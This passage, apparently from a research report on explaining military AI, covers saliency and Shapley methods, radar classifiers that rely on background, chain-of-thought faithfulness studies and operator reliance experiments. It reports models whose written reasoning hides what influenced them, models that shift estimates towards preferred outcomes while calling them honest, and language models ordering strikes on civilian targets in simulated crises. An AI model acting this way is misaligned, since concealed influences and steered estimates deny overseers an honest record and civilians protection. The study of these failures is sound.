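The heat signature adds 0.20 if it comes first (from 0.10 to 0.30) and 0.30 if it comes after the label (from 0.60 to 0.90), an average of 0.25. The label adds 0.50 if it comes first and 0.60 if it comes after the heat signature, an average of 0.55. The two averages add up to the full rise of 0.80. An auditor would learn from this that the label accounted for most of the rise. The auditor would need the provenance record to learn that the army moved out of the building two years ago and that the label is out of date, because v contains only the model's responses to its inputs.

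Exact Shapley values take four runs of the model for two pieces of input, but 2²⁰, or about a million, for 20 image patches, so practical versions such as KernelSHAP use a sample of the possible combinations. Someone also has to decide what "without the label" means, since a blank field, the word "unknown" and an average over other buildings may give different scores. Removing pieces one at a time can also create combinations that never occur in reality. *Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation* (2024), which deals with radar images, warns that the usual assumption of independent features often leads to incorrect explanations when a network has many features.

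### Counterfactuals, concepts and prototypes

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that would have altered the output. In the toy network, whose threshold is 0.7, the smallest change to a single pixel is to brighten the top-right one from 0.10 to 0.18, which lowers the score to just below the threshold. Finding such a change in a real image requires a search that may run the model hundreds of times. The result is often unhelpful, because the smallest change that alters a deep network's output tends to be a speckle too faint for anyone to see. Developers can restrict the search to realistic edits, such as removing an object and filling in the roof behind it, but the explanation then depends partly on the software that generates the roof.

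Counterfactuals work better on named pieces of evidence. In the invented example, removing the label lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.30, and removing the heat signature lowers it to 0.60. Either change would have removed the flag at a threshold of 0.7, so there is more than one valid counterfactual. Once the provenance record has shown that the label was stale, auditors want this calculation to find out whether the label made a difference to the flag.

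Concept-based methods test whether a model uses a concept that people can name. In a widely used version, an analyst collects pictures with and without gun barrels, runs both sets through the network and records the numbers in one of its layers. A simple classifier then finds the direction in those numbers that separates the two sets. If moving a tank image's numbers slightly in that direction raises the "tank" score, the network is sensitive to something that correlates with gun barrels. The analyst repeats this for many tank images and reports the proportion in which the score rises. The method finds only concepts that somebody thought to test, so it would miss the influence of roof vents if nobody investigating the bakery thought of them.

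Prototype networks classify an image by how closely parts of it resemble patches from their training images. The network in *This Looks Like That* (Chen et al., 2019) selects patches typical of each class during training, and it can display each one beside the matching part of a new image. On pictures of birds and cars, its accuracy came within a few percentage points of that of ordinary networks. If such a network mistook a bakery for a missile depot because of a vent, an officer who saw the two buildings' vents side by side would understand the mistake immediately. But the network measures resemblance using its own internal numbers, so two patches it scores as similar may have nothing in common that a person can see.

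The methods differ in what an auditor can learn from them and in what they cost.

| Method | What it helps to find out | Work per explanation | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map, Grad-CAM | Where is the score sensitive? | One run and one gradient calculation | None |
| LIME, RISE | Which visible regions raise the score? | Hundreds or thousands of runs | None |
| Shapley values | How much of the rise belongs to each piece? | 2ⁿ runs, or a sample | None |
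| Counterfactual | What change would have altered the output? | A search, often with hundreds of runs | None |
| Concept test | Does a named idea affect the class? | Sets of example images and many gradients | None |
| Prototype network | Which training examples does this resemble? | One run | Often a few points |
| Other readable models | Which terms add up to the score? | One run | From none to severe |

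### Tests of faithfulness

A method that leaves the model's accuracy unchanged can still give a false account of the model. A basic check is to replace the trained weights with random numbers and see whether the explanation changes, as Adebayo and colleagues did in 2018. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports that some saliency methods produced similar maps afterwards, so those maps cannot have shown what the model had learned. They mostly traced the edges of objects, which look meaningful to people. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. In the sign-language work, too, the Grad-CAM maps became nearly uniform once the last part of the network was random. Passing this check rules out only the worst failure, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong region.

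Deletion tests are more demanding. The tester removes parts of the image in the order in which the heat map ranks them, and the model's confidence should fall quickly if the ranking is faithful. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) applied such a test to saliency methods for a breast-scan classifier, using 116 test cases. They scored each method by the model's average confidence during the deletion, where lower is better. When they made the network skip the deleted patches, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and a random order 0.512. When they painted the patches black instead, the scores were 0.347 and 0.355, so the test barely separated Grad-CAM from a random order. Black squares are so unlike anything in a normal scan that they disrupt the model's output wherever they are. A supplier that tested its heat maps with black patches could therefore reject a useful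 method or find no fault in a useless one. The classifier was right in only 57 per cent of cases, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to better models, but the problem with black squares probably does.

Explanation methods can also be tested on artificial data for which the correct explanation is known. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trained a network to recognise 47 classes of artificial bird from their silhouettes. They measured the importance of each beak, wing or tail by deleting it and recording how far the network's score fell. The training set already included birds with missing parts, so the deletions did not confuse the network. They then compared six explanation methods with the measured importance. The overlap was only 0.29 to 0.38, where 1 is perfect. LIME had the lowest overlap but scored 0.93 on a separate measure, on which gradients scored 0.50 and a random map scores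 0.5. LIME separated the bird from the background well but assigned importance to the wrong parts of the bird. On simple tables with three columns, the order was quite different, with an overlap of 0.98 for gradients and 0.56 for LIME.

These figures probably make the methods look somewhat worse than they are. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues allowed KernelSHAP very few samples, only 25 per image. Their standard of truth is also only one of several. In the invented target example, deleting one piece at a time gives 0.30 for the heat signature and 0.60 for the label, while the exact Shapley values are 0.25 and 0.55, so even a perfect Shapley calculation would be scored as partly wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers use several measures of faithfulness that are not equivalent. One of them checks whether the shares add up to the change in the score. Shapley values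 always do so by construction, so their total of 0.80 in the example is no evidence that the division is right.

Explanation methods can highlight different parts of the same image, which researchers call the disagreement problem. In an inquiry, each side could choose the map that supports its case. A ministry's expert could present one that highlights the truck, and a victim's expert one that highlights the bakery's chimney. Someone could also make the maps misleading on purpose. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) describes work in which researchers retrained a model to make its saliency maps unreliable. It also reports a theoretical result that, under very general assumptions, a large positive attribution does not prove that the feature was important for the prediction.

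### Radar images and their backgrounds

Despite these weaknesses, explanation methods have helped to expose a serious flaw in military target recognition. Much of the evidence concerns MSTAR, a public collection of 1990s radar images of ten military vehicles. Deep networks classify about 99 per cent of its standard test images correctly. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) divided each image into the vehicle, its radar shadow and the surrounding ground, and computed Shapley values for the three regions. This required only eight versions of each image, one for each combination of regions. They filled the missing regions with faint noise, because plain black would have looked like a shadow.

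In eight networks with test accuracies of 93 to 98 per cent, the ground received between 27 and 50 per cent of the credit. In the most accurate network, the ground received 50 per cent and the vehicle 27. All the scenes were flat grassland, though the height and wetness of the plants varied. Each type of vehicle had a characteristic contrast with its surroundings in both the training and the test images. When Li and colleagues varied this contrast at random during training, the ground's share fell, which confirmed that contrast was part of the cause. However, the larger networks continued to rely on the texture of the ground.

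Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested the same suspicion without any explanation method. He cut a square containing the vehicle out of every image, then trained and tested a network on what was left. The network still identified the missing vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance. On ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection with 40 types of civilian vehicle, the figure was 63.3 per cent, against 2.5 per cent by chance. This proves that the background is often enough to identify the vehicle, but not that a network given the whole image uses it. Better evidence that it does comes from a test in new surroundings. A network trained on whole images from simple scenes recognised 22.8 per cent of vehicles in unfamiliar, cluttered ones. The extra information had made it less accurate, since a network that had only ever received the vehicle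 recognised 30.8 per cent.

Earlier work that Shaya summarises reached similar conclusions. Heiligers and Huizing used Grad-CAM on an MSTAR network and found that it relied on the ground for six of the ten classes. Belloni and colleagues removed the ground from a trained classifier's test images, and its accuracy dropped from 98 to 33 per cent. Heat maps, Shapley values and plain experiments have different weaknesses, so their agreement is fairly convincing. A network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more.

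Most published examples from closer to operations are demonstrations. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German defence manufacturer HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes a fictional submarine officer who watches ships through a periscope camera. A classifier gives a whaling ship 28 per cent for "training ship", which the paper treats as a civilian class, and 20 per cent for "patrol boat". Two RISE maps show that the bow raised the military score and the rigging raised the civilian one. The officer zooms in on the bow, recognises a harpoon and concludes that the ship is a whaler. The image and maps are real, but the paper's team chose the image to make the point. The map also showed only where to look, and a person had to recognise the harpoon, which would be much harder in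 a grainy radar image.

### DARPA's programme and Rudin's objection

Many of these methods developed in a field that the US military did much to create. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, launched its explainable AI programme in 2016. The field adopted the programme's aims, which *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) quotes as producing more explainable models that keep a high level of performance, and enabling people to understand, appropriately trust and manage them. DARPA invited research on deep networks with more meaningful features, models that are interpretable from the start, and techniques that infer an explanation from any black box.

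The DARPA programme ended in 2021. Its technical results included RISE, from a team at Boston University, and a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for matching single units of a network with things such as trees or doors. The MIT method compared the parts of an image where each unit responded with the image's labelled regions. It at least partly answers the complaint that nobody knows what a unit stands for, though many units match nothing. DARPA's teams also released a public software toolkit, but they did not produce a method that suits every model and user. Mohan adds that the effort of interpreting explanations could hinder users' performance.

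DARPA's call for proposals contained a chart on which deep learning had the best performance and the worst explainability, and decision trees the reverse. The American computer scientist Cynthia Rudin reprinted the chart in a 2019 article as a "fictional depiction", because it was not based on measurements. The article argues for the position stated in its title, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*.

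Rudin argues that if a simple explanation agreed with a black box in every case, it could replace the black box. An explanation that is simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere, and its user cannot tell where. If it matches the model 90 per cent of the time, it misdescribes one decision in ten, which may include the one under investigation. Rudin also objects that saliency maps show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "flute" on the same photograph of a dog look much alike. She also denies that simple models have to be less accurate. Where the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as age or number of previous offences, they often do about as well as complex ones. Many different models usually fit a dataset almost equally well, and she thinks at least one of them is likely to be interpretable.

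Readable models are hard to apply to target detection because the inputs are pixels, and a pixel's brightness means nothing on its own. Nobody has written a short list of rules that finds trucks in drone footage as well as a deep network does. Mohan reports that readable models have proved hard to scale up and that better performance tends to come with less explainability. For images, Rudin proposes the prototype network, which she helped to develop. It keeps the deep layers and makes only the last step readable, so the network still learns what counts as similar.

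In *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) take a more ambitious approach to radar by building a classifier that adds up weighted, recognizable features. They illustrate the idea with fruit: 0.35 × red + 0.40 × round + 0.25 × small = apple. For vehicles, the features are physical shapes that reflect radar waves in known ways, such as cylinders, spheres and corners where two or three flat plates meet. Their software first estimates these reflectors from the radar signal and groups them by type. It then trains a deep network whose internal features split into parts that match the groups, and a shallow classifier adds up the parts with visible weights. Wang and colleagues report superior accuracy on four benchmark datasets, which is evidence against a fixed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But the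 split is approximate, and a part named "cylinder" might also contain some signal from wet grass, which would make its name misleading. The tests that Li and Shaya used could show whether this happens.

Rudin's argument is much stronger for the later steps of the loop than for the detector. Software that ranks targets by distance, fuel, time and a database label, or rates people by their phone calls, uses inputs that already have names. The invented model with a heat signature and a label has only four possible outputs, so a table of them would explain it completely. A force that uses a deep network for this kind of task accepts opacity that it could probably avoid while giving up little. It has less choice for raw imagery, at least for now.

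Wood argues that explanations mainly help designers and troubleshooters, because soldiers chiefly need to predict when a system will fail. Preece and colleagues compare this with medicine, where doctors prescribe some drugs on solid evidence that they work without knowing exactly how. Investigating a strike is a form of troubleshooting, so explanation methods should help investigators more than they helped the operator. Auditors of the bakery strike could treat the heat map as a hypothesis and test it by editing the vent out of the image and rerunning the stored detector. They could then run the detector on images of a few hundred other roofs, with and without vents. If it flagged far more of the roofs with vents, they would have found a defect that ordinary testing could have caught, and they could ask who had been responsible for the tests.

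## Methods for explaining planning systems and language models

Plans are harder to explain than a detector's scores. A detector turns one image into one score, so the auditors of the bakery strike could edit the image and run the detector again. A planning program, however, may recommend crossing a river at the northern bridge because of an event it predicts six moves later, such as an enemy battery running out of shells. If a language model wrote the recommendation, the wording also depends on the instructions in the prompt, the documents the software retrieved, and every word the model had already written. A change in any of these could change the answer, and most of them never appear on the commander's screen.

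Thom Hawkins, a US Army project officer, describes the problem from the staff's side in an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. A soldier told Hawkins that his own commander would punch him in the face if he justified a plan with "the computer said so". Hawkins wants staff to be able to question a plan and revise it step by step with the machine. How much they can trust the answers depends on the kind of planning system.

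### Agents that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent plays a simulated game many thousands of times, receives points for what happens, and adjusts its weights to collect more points over the whole game. A common type of agent estimates a value Q(s, a), the total of future points it can expect after taking action a in situation s, and picks the action with the highest value. That total alone would tell a commander very little. Developers can make it more informative by training the agent to keep a separate estimate for each kind of point:

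Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + Q₃(s, a)

In an invented air-defence game, an unidentified aircraft is approaching a base, and the agent has three options.

| Expected points for | Fire now | Wait a minute | Send a fighter to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the base | 60 | 45 | 52 |
| Hitting an airliner | −20 | −4 | −6 |
| Using up missiles and fuel | −5 | −1 | −9 |
| **Total** | **35** | **40** | **37** |

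The agent waits, and a commander who asks why it did not fire can find the answer in the first two columns. Waiting gives up 15 points of protection but avoids losing 16 points for expected harm to airliners and 4 points for missiles fired. The expected harm to airliners alone outweighs the lost protection, so a short explanation can leave out the missiles.

An investigator would care more about where the points came from. If the developers had set half the penalty for hitting an airliner, the totals would be 45, 42 and 40, and the agent would have fired. An inquiry can ask who chose that penalty and who approved it. The explanation is faithful in that the agent does compare these sums. But each number is a network's estimate, and the table doesn't show why the network's estimate for waiting is only −4. One possible reason is that airliners in the simulator never left their corridors.

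Another method explains the agent with a simpler copy, called a surrogate policy. Engineers record the agent's choices in perhaps 10,000 situations and fit a short decision tree to them. The tree might have the system fire if an aircraft is below 1,000 metres and sends no identification signal, and otherwise wait. A commander could read that rule before the system enters service and object that a damaged airliner would meet both conditions. The copy is less reliable as evidence about a particular engagement. A tree that matches 95 per cent of single choices would match every choice in a 20-move game only about 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰) if its errors were independent. Rudin's objection to simplified explanations applies here too, and the mismatches probably cluster in rare situations, the ones that lead to inquiries.

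Staff can also ask the software to compare whole courses of action. It fixes the commander's preferred southern bridge as the first move, simulates both that plan and the northern one a few hundred times, and reports where they diverge. The company might arrive on time in 170 of 200 games by the northern bridge and in 120 of 200 by the southern one, with a narrow road accounting for most of the difference. The explanation depends on the alternative, so in a comparison with a ferry the main reason might be the weather. After the event, investigators can compare the planner's predictions with what happened. But if the simulator contained no refugees on the northern road, they could not have counted against either plan.

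### Citations and prompts

Many language-model assistants search an archive for passages that resemble the question, add them to the prompt and write an answer with references. A commander can open the cited report and check its date. An investigator can use the reference to begin tracing where the claim came from, which a heat map does not allow.

Hawkins noted that early versions of ChatGPT sometimes attributed non-existent works to real authors. Software can catch this by checking that each cited document exists, but it is harder to check that the document supports the claim. Even a reference that supports the claim may not have influenced it. In a hypothetical case, an assistant answers that a warehouse is in military use and cites a patrol report from May. The prompt also contained the sentence "The commander believes the site is active." An investigator deletes the patrol report and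 runs the model 50 times, and it still answers yes in 48 runs. With the report restored and the sentence about the commander deleted, it answers yes in only 20 of 50 runs. The citation was accurate, but the answer depended more on the commander's opinion than on the report. To discover this, the investigator needed the complete prompt, including the parts the answer did not cite.

Some suppliers offer explanations on request. According to Wood and colleagues, Palantir claims that MetaConstellation users can ask in plain language for clarification of its outputs. If a user asks about a ranking that a separate model produced, the language model that answers has only the information about that ranking that the software passes to it. It may then give a plausible reason that played no part in producing the ranking.

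### Written reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is itself an output of the model, so it can omit or misstate what drove the answer, even though it reads much like a staff officer's memo and seems to provide the record that investigators lack when they examine a detector.

In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning acknowledges what influenced their answers. They asked each multiple-choice question on a factual subject twice, once plainly and once with a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the cued answer, and a second model judged whether the written reasoning described the cue's influence. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, described the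 professor's influence in 59 per cent of its switches, against 7 per cent for the non-reasoning model built on the same base. The rates for other cues were lower.

| Cue | DeepSeek-R1 | Best non-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 59% | 13% |
| A long argument for one option | 34% | 2% |
| A black square that marked the right answer in earlier examples | 25% | 3% |
| A wrong answer inserted as the model's own | 6% | 0% |
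| The follow-up "Are you sure?" | near 0% | near 0% |

Chua and Evans suspect that training explains part of the difference. Developers have usually trained non-reasoning models with a second model that scores the whole text, and this second model may reward a tidy argument over an admission that a cue influenced the answer. When Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as a stand-in for the scorer, it preferred the answers that didn't mention the cue.

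*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, ranging from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference. Acknowledgement was highest, at 79.4 per cent, when the hint came from a supposedly stolen answer key. It fell to 53.9 per cent for an expert's opinion and 35.5 per cent for a claim that the model had given the same answer before. The last two results should worry military users most, because senior opinions and earlier assessments are common in a headquarters.

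The percentages depend heavily on the judge. A different procedure, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models, put the overall rate at 82.6 per cent and raised Qwen3.5-27B's rate from 68.3 to 98.9 per cent. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is also about 36 percentage points higher than that of an earlier study with the same kinds of hint. He attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a possible change in the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A supplier's claim that its model's reasoning is "90 per cent faithful" would therefore mean little unless the supplier also named the test and the judge.

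Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer normally shown to users. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 per cent. Young interprets this gap as suppression, though the final answers may also have been short because the questions were multiple choice. A log that keeps only the final answers would omit most mentions of the hint.

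### Influences that nobody planted

Hints are artificial, and newer models often ignore them. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences already present in realistic job, loan and university applications. Their software has a language model propose factors that might matter in a set of applications. It then writes two versions of each application that differ in one factor and counts how many of the tested model's decisions flip in each direction. If flips in one direction clearly outnumber flips in the other and the model's reasoning seldom cites the factor, the software reports a hidden bias.

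In one loan file, a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The stated reason in one version was that the applicant's debts were too high, and in the other that a good credit record outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 files, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped cited religion. An investigator with only one file could not have seen this pattern. The same method could test whether a district's name changes how a model assesses otherwise identical reports of suspicious activity.

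*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that, for every model it tested except GPT-4o, the steps written for opposite conclusions on the same question were nearly as similar as those written for matching conclusions. A reviewer who found such steps sensible would have no good reason to prefer one conclusion to the other.

A model's preferences can also affect its estimates. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that an estimate on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause and one on the other side to a bad cause. The threshold was the model's median answer without the bet, so an unbiased model would land on the good side half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58 per cent.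 In one run with a threshold of 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 revised its estimate from 54 million to 48, then 41, then 36 million, while its summarised reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest. Qwen models often wrote that they were aiming for the good cause.

Military decisions can depend on whether an estimate crosses a threshold. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites a report that in Afghanistan in 2008, an urban strike expected to cause 35 civilian casualties could need approval from as high up as the Secretary of Defense. A model biased towards one side of such a limit could produce calculations that looked neutral at every step. An investigator with the full original reasoning might still notice that the estimates kept moving until they passed the limit. But developers of closed models often release only summaries, which can differ from the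 original. In a test unrelated to targeting, Betley and colleagues found that summaries of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning were more candid about its bias than the reasoning itself, probably because summarising dropped some assertions of honesty and added causes that the original had not stated.

### The case for using explanations anyway

A model's written reasoning can be faithful even if it omits a hint the model was given, a position that *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) takes in its subtitle. For instance, a professor's opinion might lead a model to examine option D first, and the steps it then writes might produce the answer even though they don't mention the opinion.

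Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, judged explanations by whether they help an observer predict what the model will do next. A model first decides, say, whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model then predicts the first one's answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

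(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80 to 85 per cent, the score is 0.05/0.20, or 25 per cent. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations other models wrote for the same answers, which suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about it that other models lack.

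Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled every predictor that read them into guessing wrong. In a dilemma about a car with failed brakes, GPT-5.2 let the car continue straight into four men, citing the principle that it should not take active measures. When the sexes of the two groups were exchanged, it swerved. A commander who had approved the system because of that principle would have misjudged it. Explanations seem useful for forming expectations about a model over many cases, but they are weak evidence of why it gave a particular answer.

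Investigators can also test a model's written reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes restarting the model from different points in its text to find where a hint takes effect. For example, the fourth sentence of an assistant's reasoning might call a truck a probable launcher. If the assistant concludes "strike" in 20 of 100 restarts after the third sentence and in 70 of 100 after the fourth, investigators would then ask what in the prompt made the fourth sentence likely.

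Developers may be able to train models to disclose more. *CRoS* (2026) gives examples in which a model trained with its method discloses a misleading hint that another model omits, but a few examples do not show how often this happens. However, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) states that a developer reported in September 2026 that a new model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

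### Features inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to avoid relying on the model's own account by examining the numbers inside it. While a language model processes a word, each layer holds a list of thousands of numbers, x. Single numbers in the list rarely match a concept, so researchers look for directions, meaning particular combinations of numbers that tend to rise together. One widely used tool, the sparse autoencoder, learns a large set of directions d and rewrites x as a sum of a few of them:

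x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Most of the strengths f are zero. Researchers read the texts in which a direction is strong and name the direction after what those texts share, such as "hospital" or "uncertainty". This method can find concepts that nobody thought to look for, whereas the concept tests used on image detectors require someone to choose a concept first. To check that a direction matters, researchers set its strength to zero and see whether the model's answer changes.

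Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a related method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the one, which is a correct way to add but not the one the network had used.

An investigator could use such methods to find an influence on a model's answer that does not appear in its written reasoning. They would be of little use to a commander during an operation. They require the model's stored weights, which the supplier may refuse to hand over, and weeks of specialist work may explain only part of one answer. People have to guess what each feature represents, and the features together never fully reproduce the model's internal activity. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that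 their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Simulated crises

There is little public evidence of how language models choose between military options in the field, so researchers use simulations. Drinkall adapted a 2024 design by Rivera and colleagues, who had measured how far models escalate a crisis. In his version, one language model plays six invented nations in an air conflict for 14 turns. Each nation can choose up to three actions per turn from a list of 30, including strikes on military, dual-use and purely civilian targets. He ran GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 through 30 simulations each, set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

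To compare how harmful the models' strikes were, Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of casualties, based on three historical attacks on that type of target. A bridge counts as 5, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210. All three models ordered strikes on civilian targets. LLaMA-3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 ordered 0.90. The mean expected casualties per civilian or dual-use strike were 28.4 for LLaMA-3.1 and 17.6 for Gemini-2.5. Across the models, this mean rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

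Gemini's average also shows that its choices varied between runs. It ordered 0.90 strikes per run, or 27 in 30 runs, so at least three runs had none and others had one or more. In 2024, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth found similar inconsistency when they had five language models answer simulated crises in free text and compared the meaning of repeated answers.

These results do not predict what a fielded system would do. Developers have since replaced all three models Drinkall tested, and armed forces may adapt a model before using it. The list of actions included a refugee camp as a target, which a lawful planning process would exclude. Each model also played against copies of itself, so one aggressive choice could provoke another, and this escalation may account for part of the difference between models. The simulated nations wrote private reasoning for every turn, but Drinkall left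 its analysis to later research, so his experiment does not show whether that reasoning mentioned what drove the strikes.

The simulations bear on how to audit such systems. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk, and an inquiry can ask who made that choice and which tests they had seen. Reruns may fail to reproduce a rare choice. If a model recommends a particular unlawful strike in 3 per cent of runs, 30 reruns have about a 40 per cent chance of never producing it (0.97³⁰). Reruns may also fail to recover the original reasoning. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a model's explanation of itself can change from run to run along with its answer, so a single run cannot show whether the explanation is faithful.

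## Whether explanations improve the operator's decision

Investigators can spend weeks testing an explanation after a strike, but armed forces also hope that explanations will help operators prevent some mistaken strikes. If the heat map for the bakery centres on a roof vent, an operator might see that this is a poor reason to call the building a weapons store, and stop the strike. To do this reliably, she has to accept the model's correct outputs and reject its wrong ones, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Automation bias leads people to accept wrong outputs, while algorithm aversion leads them to reject correct ones out of distrust.

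Trusting automated systems too much and trusting them too little have both contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) mentions two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. The automated tracking and identification of a Patriot air-defence missile failed, and the usual practice was to leave the system on its automated settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the opposite example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output.

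An explanation can reduce one failing and worsen the other, and an overall accuracy figure may hide this. In an invented example, a model gives an operator 100 outputs, and 80 are right.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 70 | 78 |
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | 8 | 2 |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 78 | 80 |

The explanations make the operator more willing to agree with the model. With them, she makes two more right decisions overall but catches only two of the model's errors instead of eight. The explanations have done harm if accepting a wrong output destroys a bakery and rejecting a right one only leads to a second look.

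### Advice and labels without reasons

Judging what explanations add requires first knowing how people treat a machine that gives none. Three experiments with military tasks, none of which included explanations, provide some evidence on this.

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their shape, practised five times without a time limit, and then identified ten more aircraft under a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. After most of these answers, they received advice from a "human analyst" or an "AI algorithm" and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

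After receiving AI advice, 20 per cent of people with the least background in AI changed their answer, compared with 25 per cent of those in the middle of the scale and 16 per cent of those at the top. A little knowledge therefore seems to make people more willing to follow a machine. People who had got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

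The advice was often right, so changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of changes that turned a wrong answer into a right one, instead of the reverse, rose with their background in AI from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent. This share is closer to a measure of appropriate reliance than the overall rate of changing.

Kahn and her colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

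| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of all rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, estimated share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after right AI advice, share of all rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were much less prone to automation bias. Part of the reason may be that they were better at the task. With two possible answers, 52 per cent is about what guessing would achieve, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. But the gap remains in the third row, where the estimates adjust for practice scores. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military education helped but say they cannot prove it. The cadets volunteered, and the two surveys took place three years apart.

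Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as algorithm aversion, but the counts cast doubt on this. The cadets had five easier rounds each, and about four in nine came with AI advice, which makes roughly 524 rounds with advice. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already chosen the answer that the AI then recommended. Cadets who kept a right answer in those rounds were not rejecting advice, so the row can't show how often cadets turned down good advice that they needed.

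The experiment at the University of New South Wales in Canberra more closely resembled a decision to kill. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues) reports two rounds in 2024 with trainee officers from the Australian Defence Force Academy, 54 in the first and 27 in the second. Each acted as the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon, protecting a reconnaissance team 500 metres away. They watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared and eventually produced an object, such as a rifle or a camera. Their orders allowed them to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had correct labels of the kind a vision model would produce, some had wrong ones and some had none.

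In the first round, participants made the right decision 78.6 per cent of the time with correct labels, 78.2 per cent without labels and 75.9 per cent with wrong ones. The researchers suspected that the footage had been too clear for labels to matter, so they darkened and blurred it for the second round. Participants were then right 69.4 per cent of the time with correct labels, 66.7 per cent without labels and 72.2 per cent with wrong ones, so they did slightly better with wrong labels than with correct ones. None of these differences was statistically significant, though a group of 27 is too small to rule out a moderate effect.

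An oddly shaped camera caused far more errors than the labels did. In clear footage of a person in military clothing with a wrong label, the study's statistical model estimated a 94 per cent chance of a right decision if the object was a rifle and 32 per cent if it was the camera. Correct labels could have helped most with the camera, but they had no significant effect on decisions overall. Participants also remained confident when they were wrong, especially in the blurred clips.

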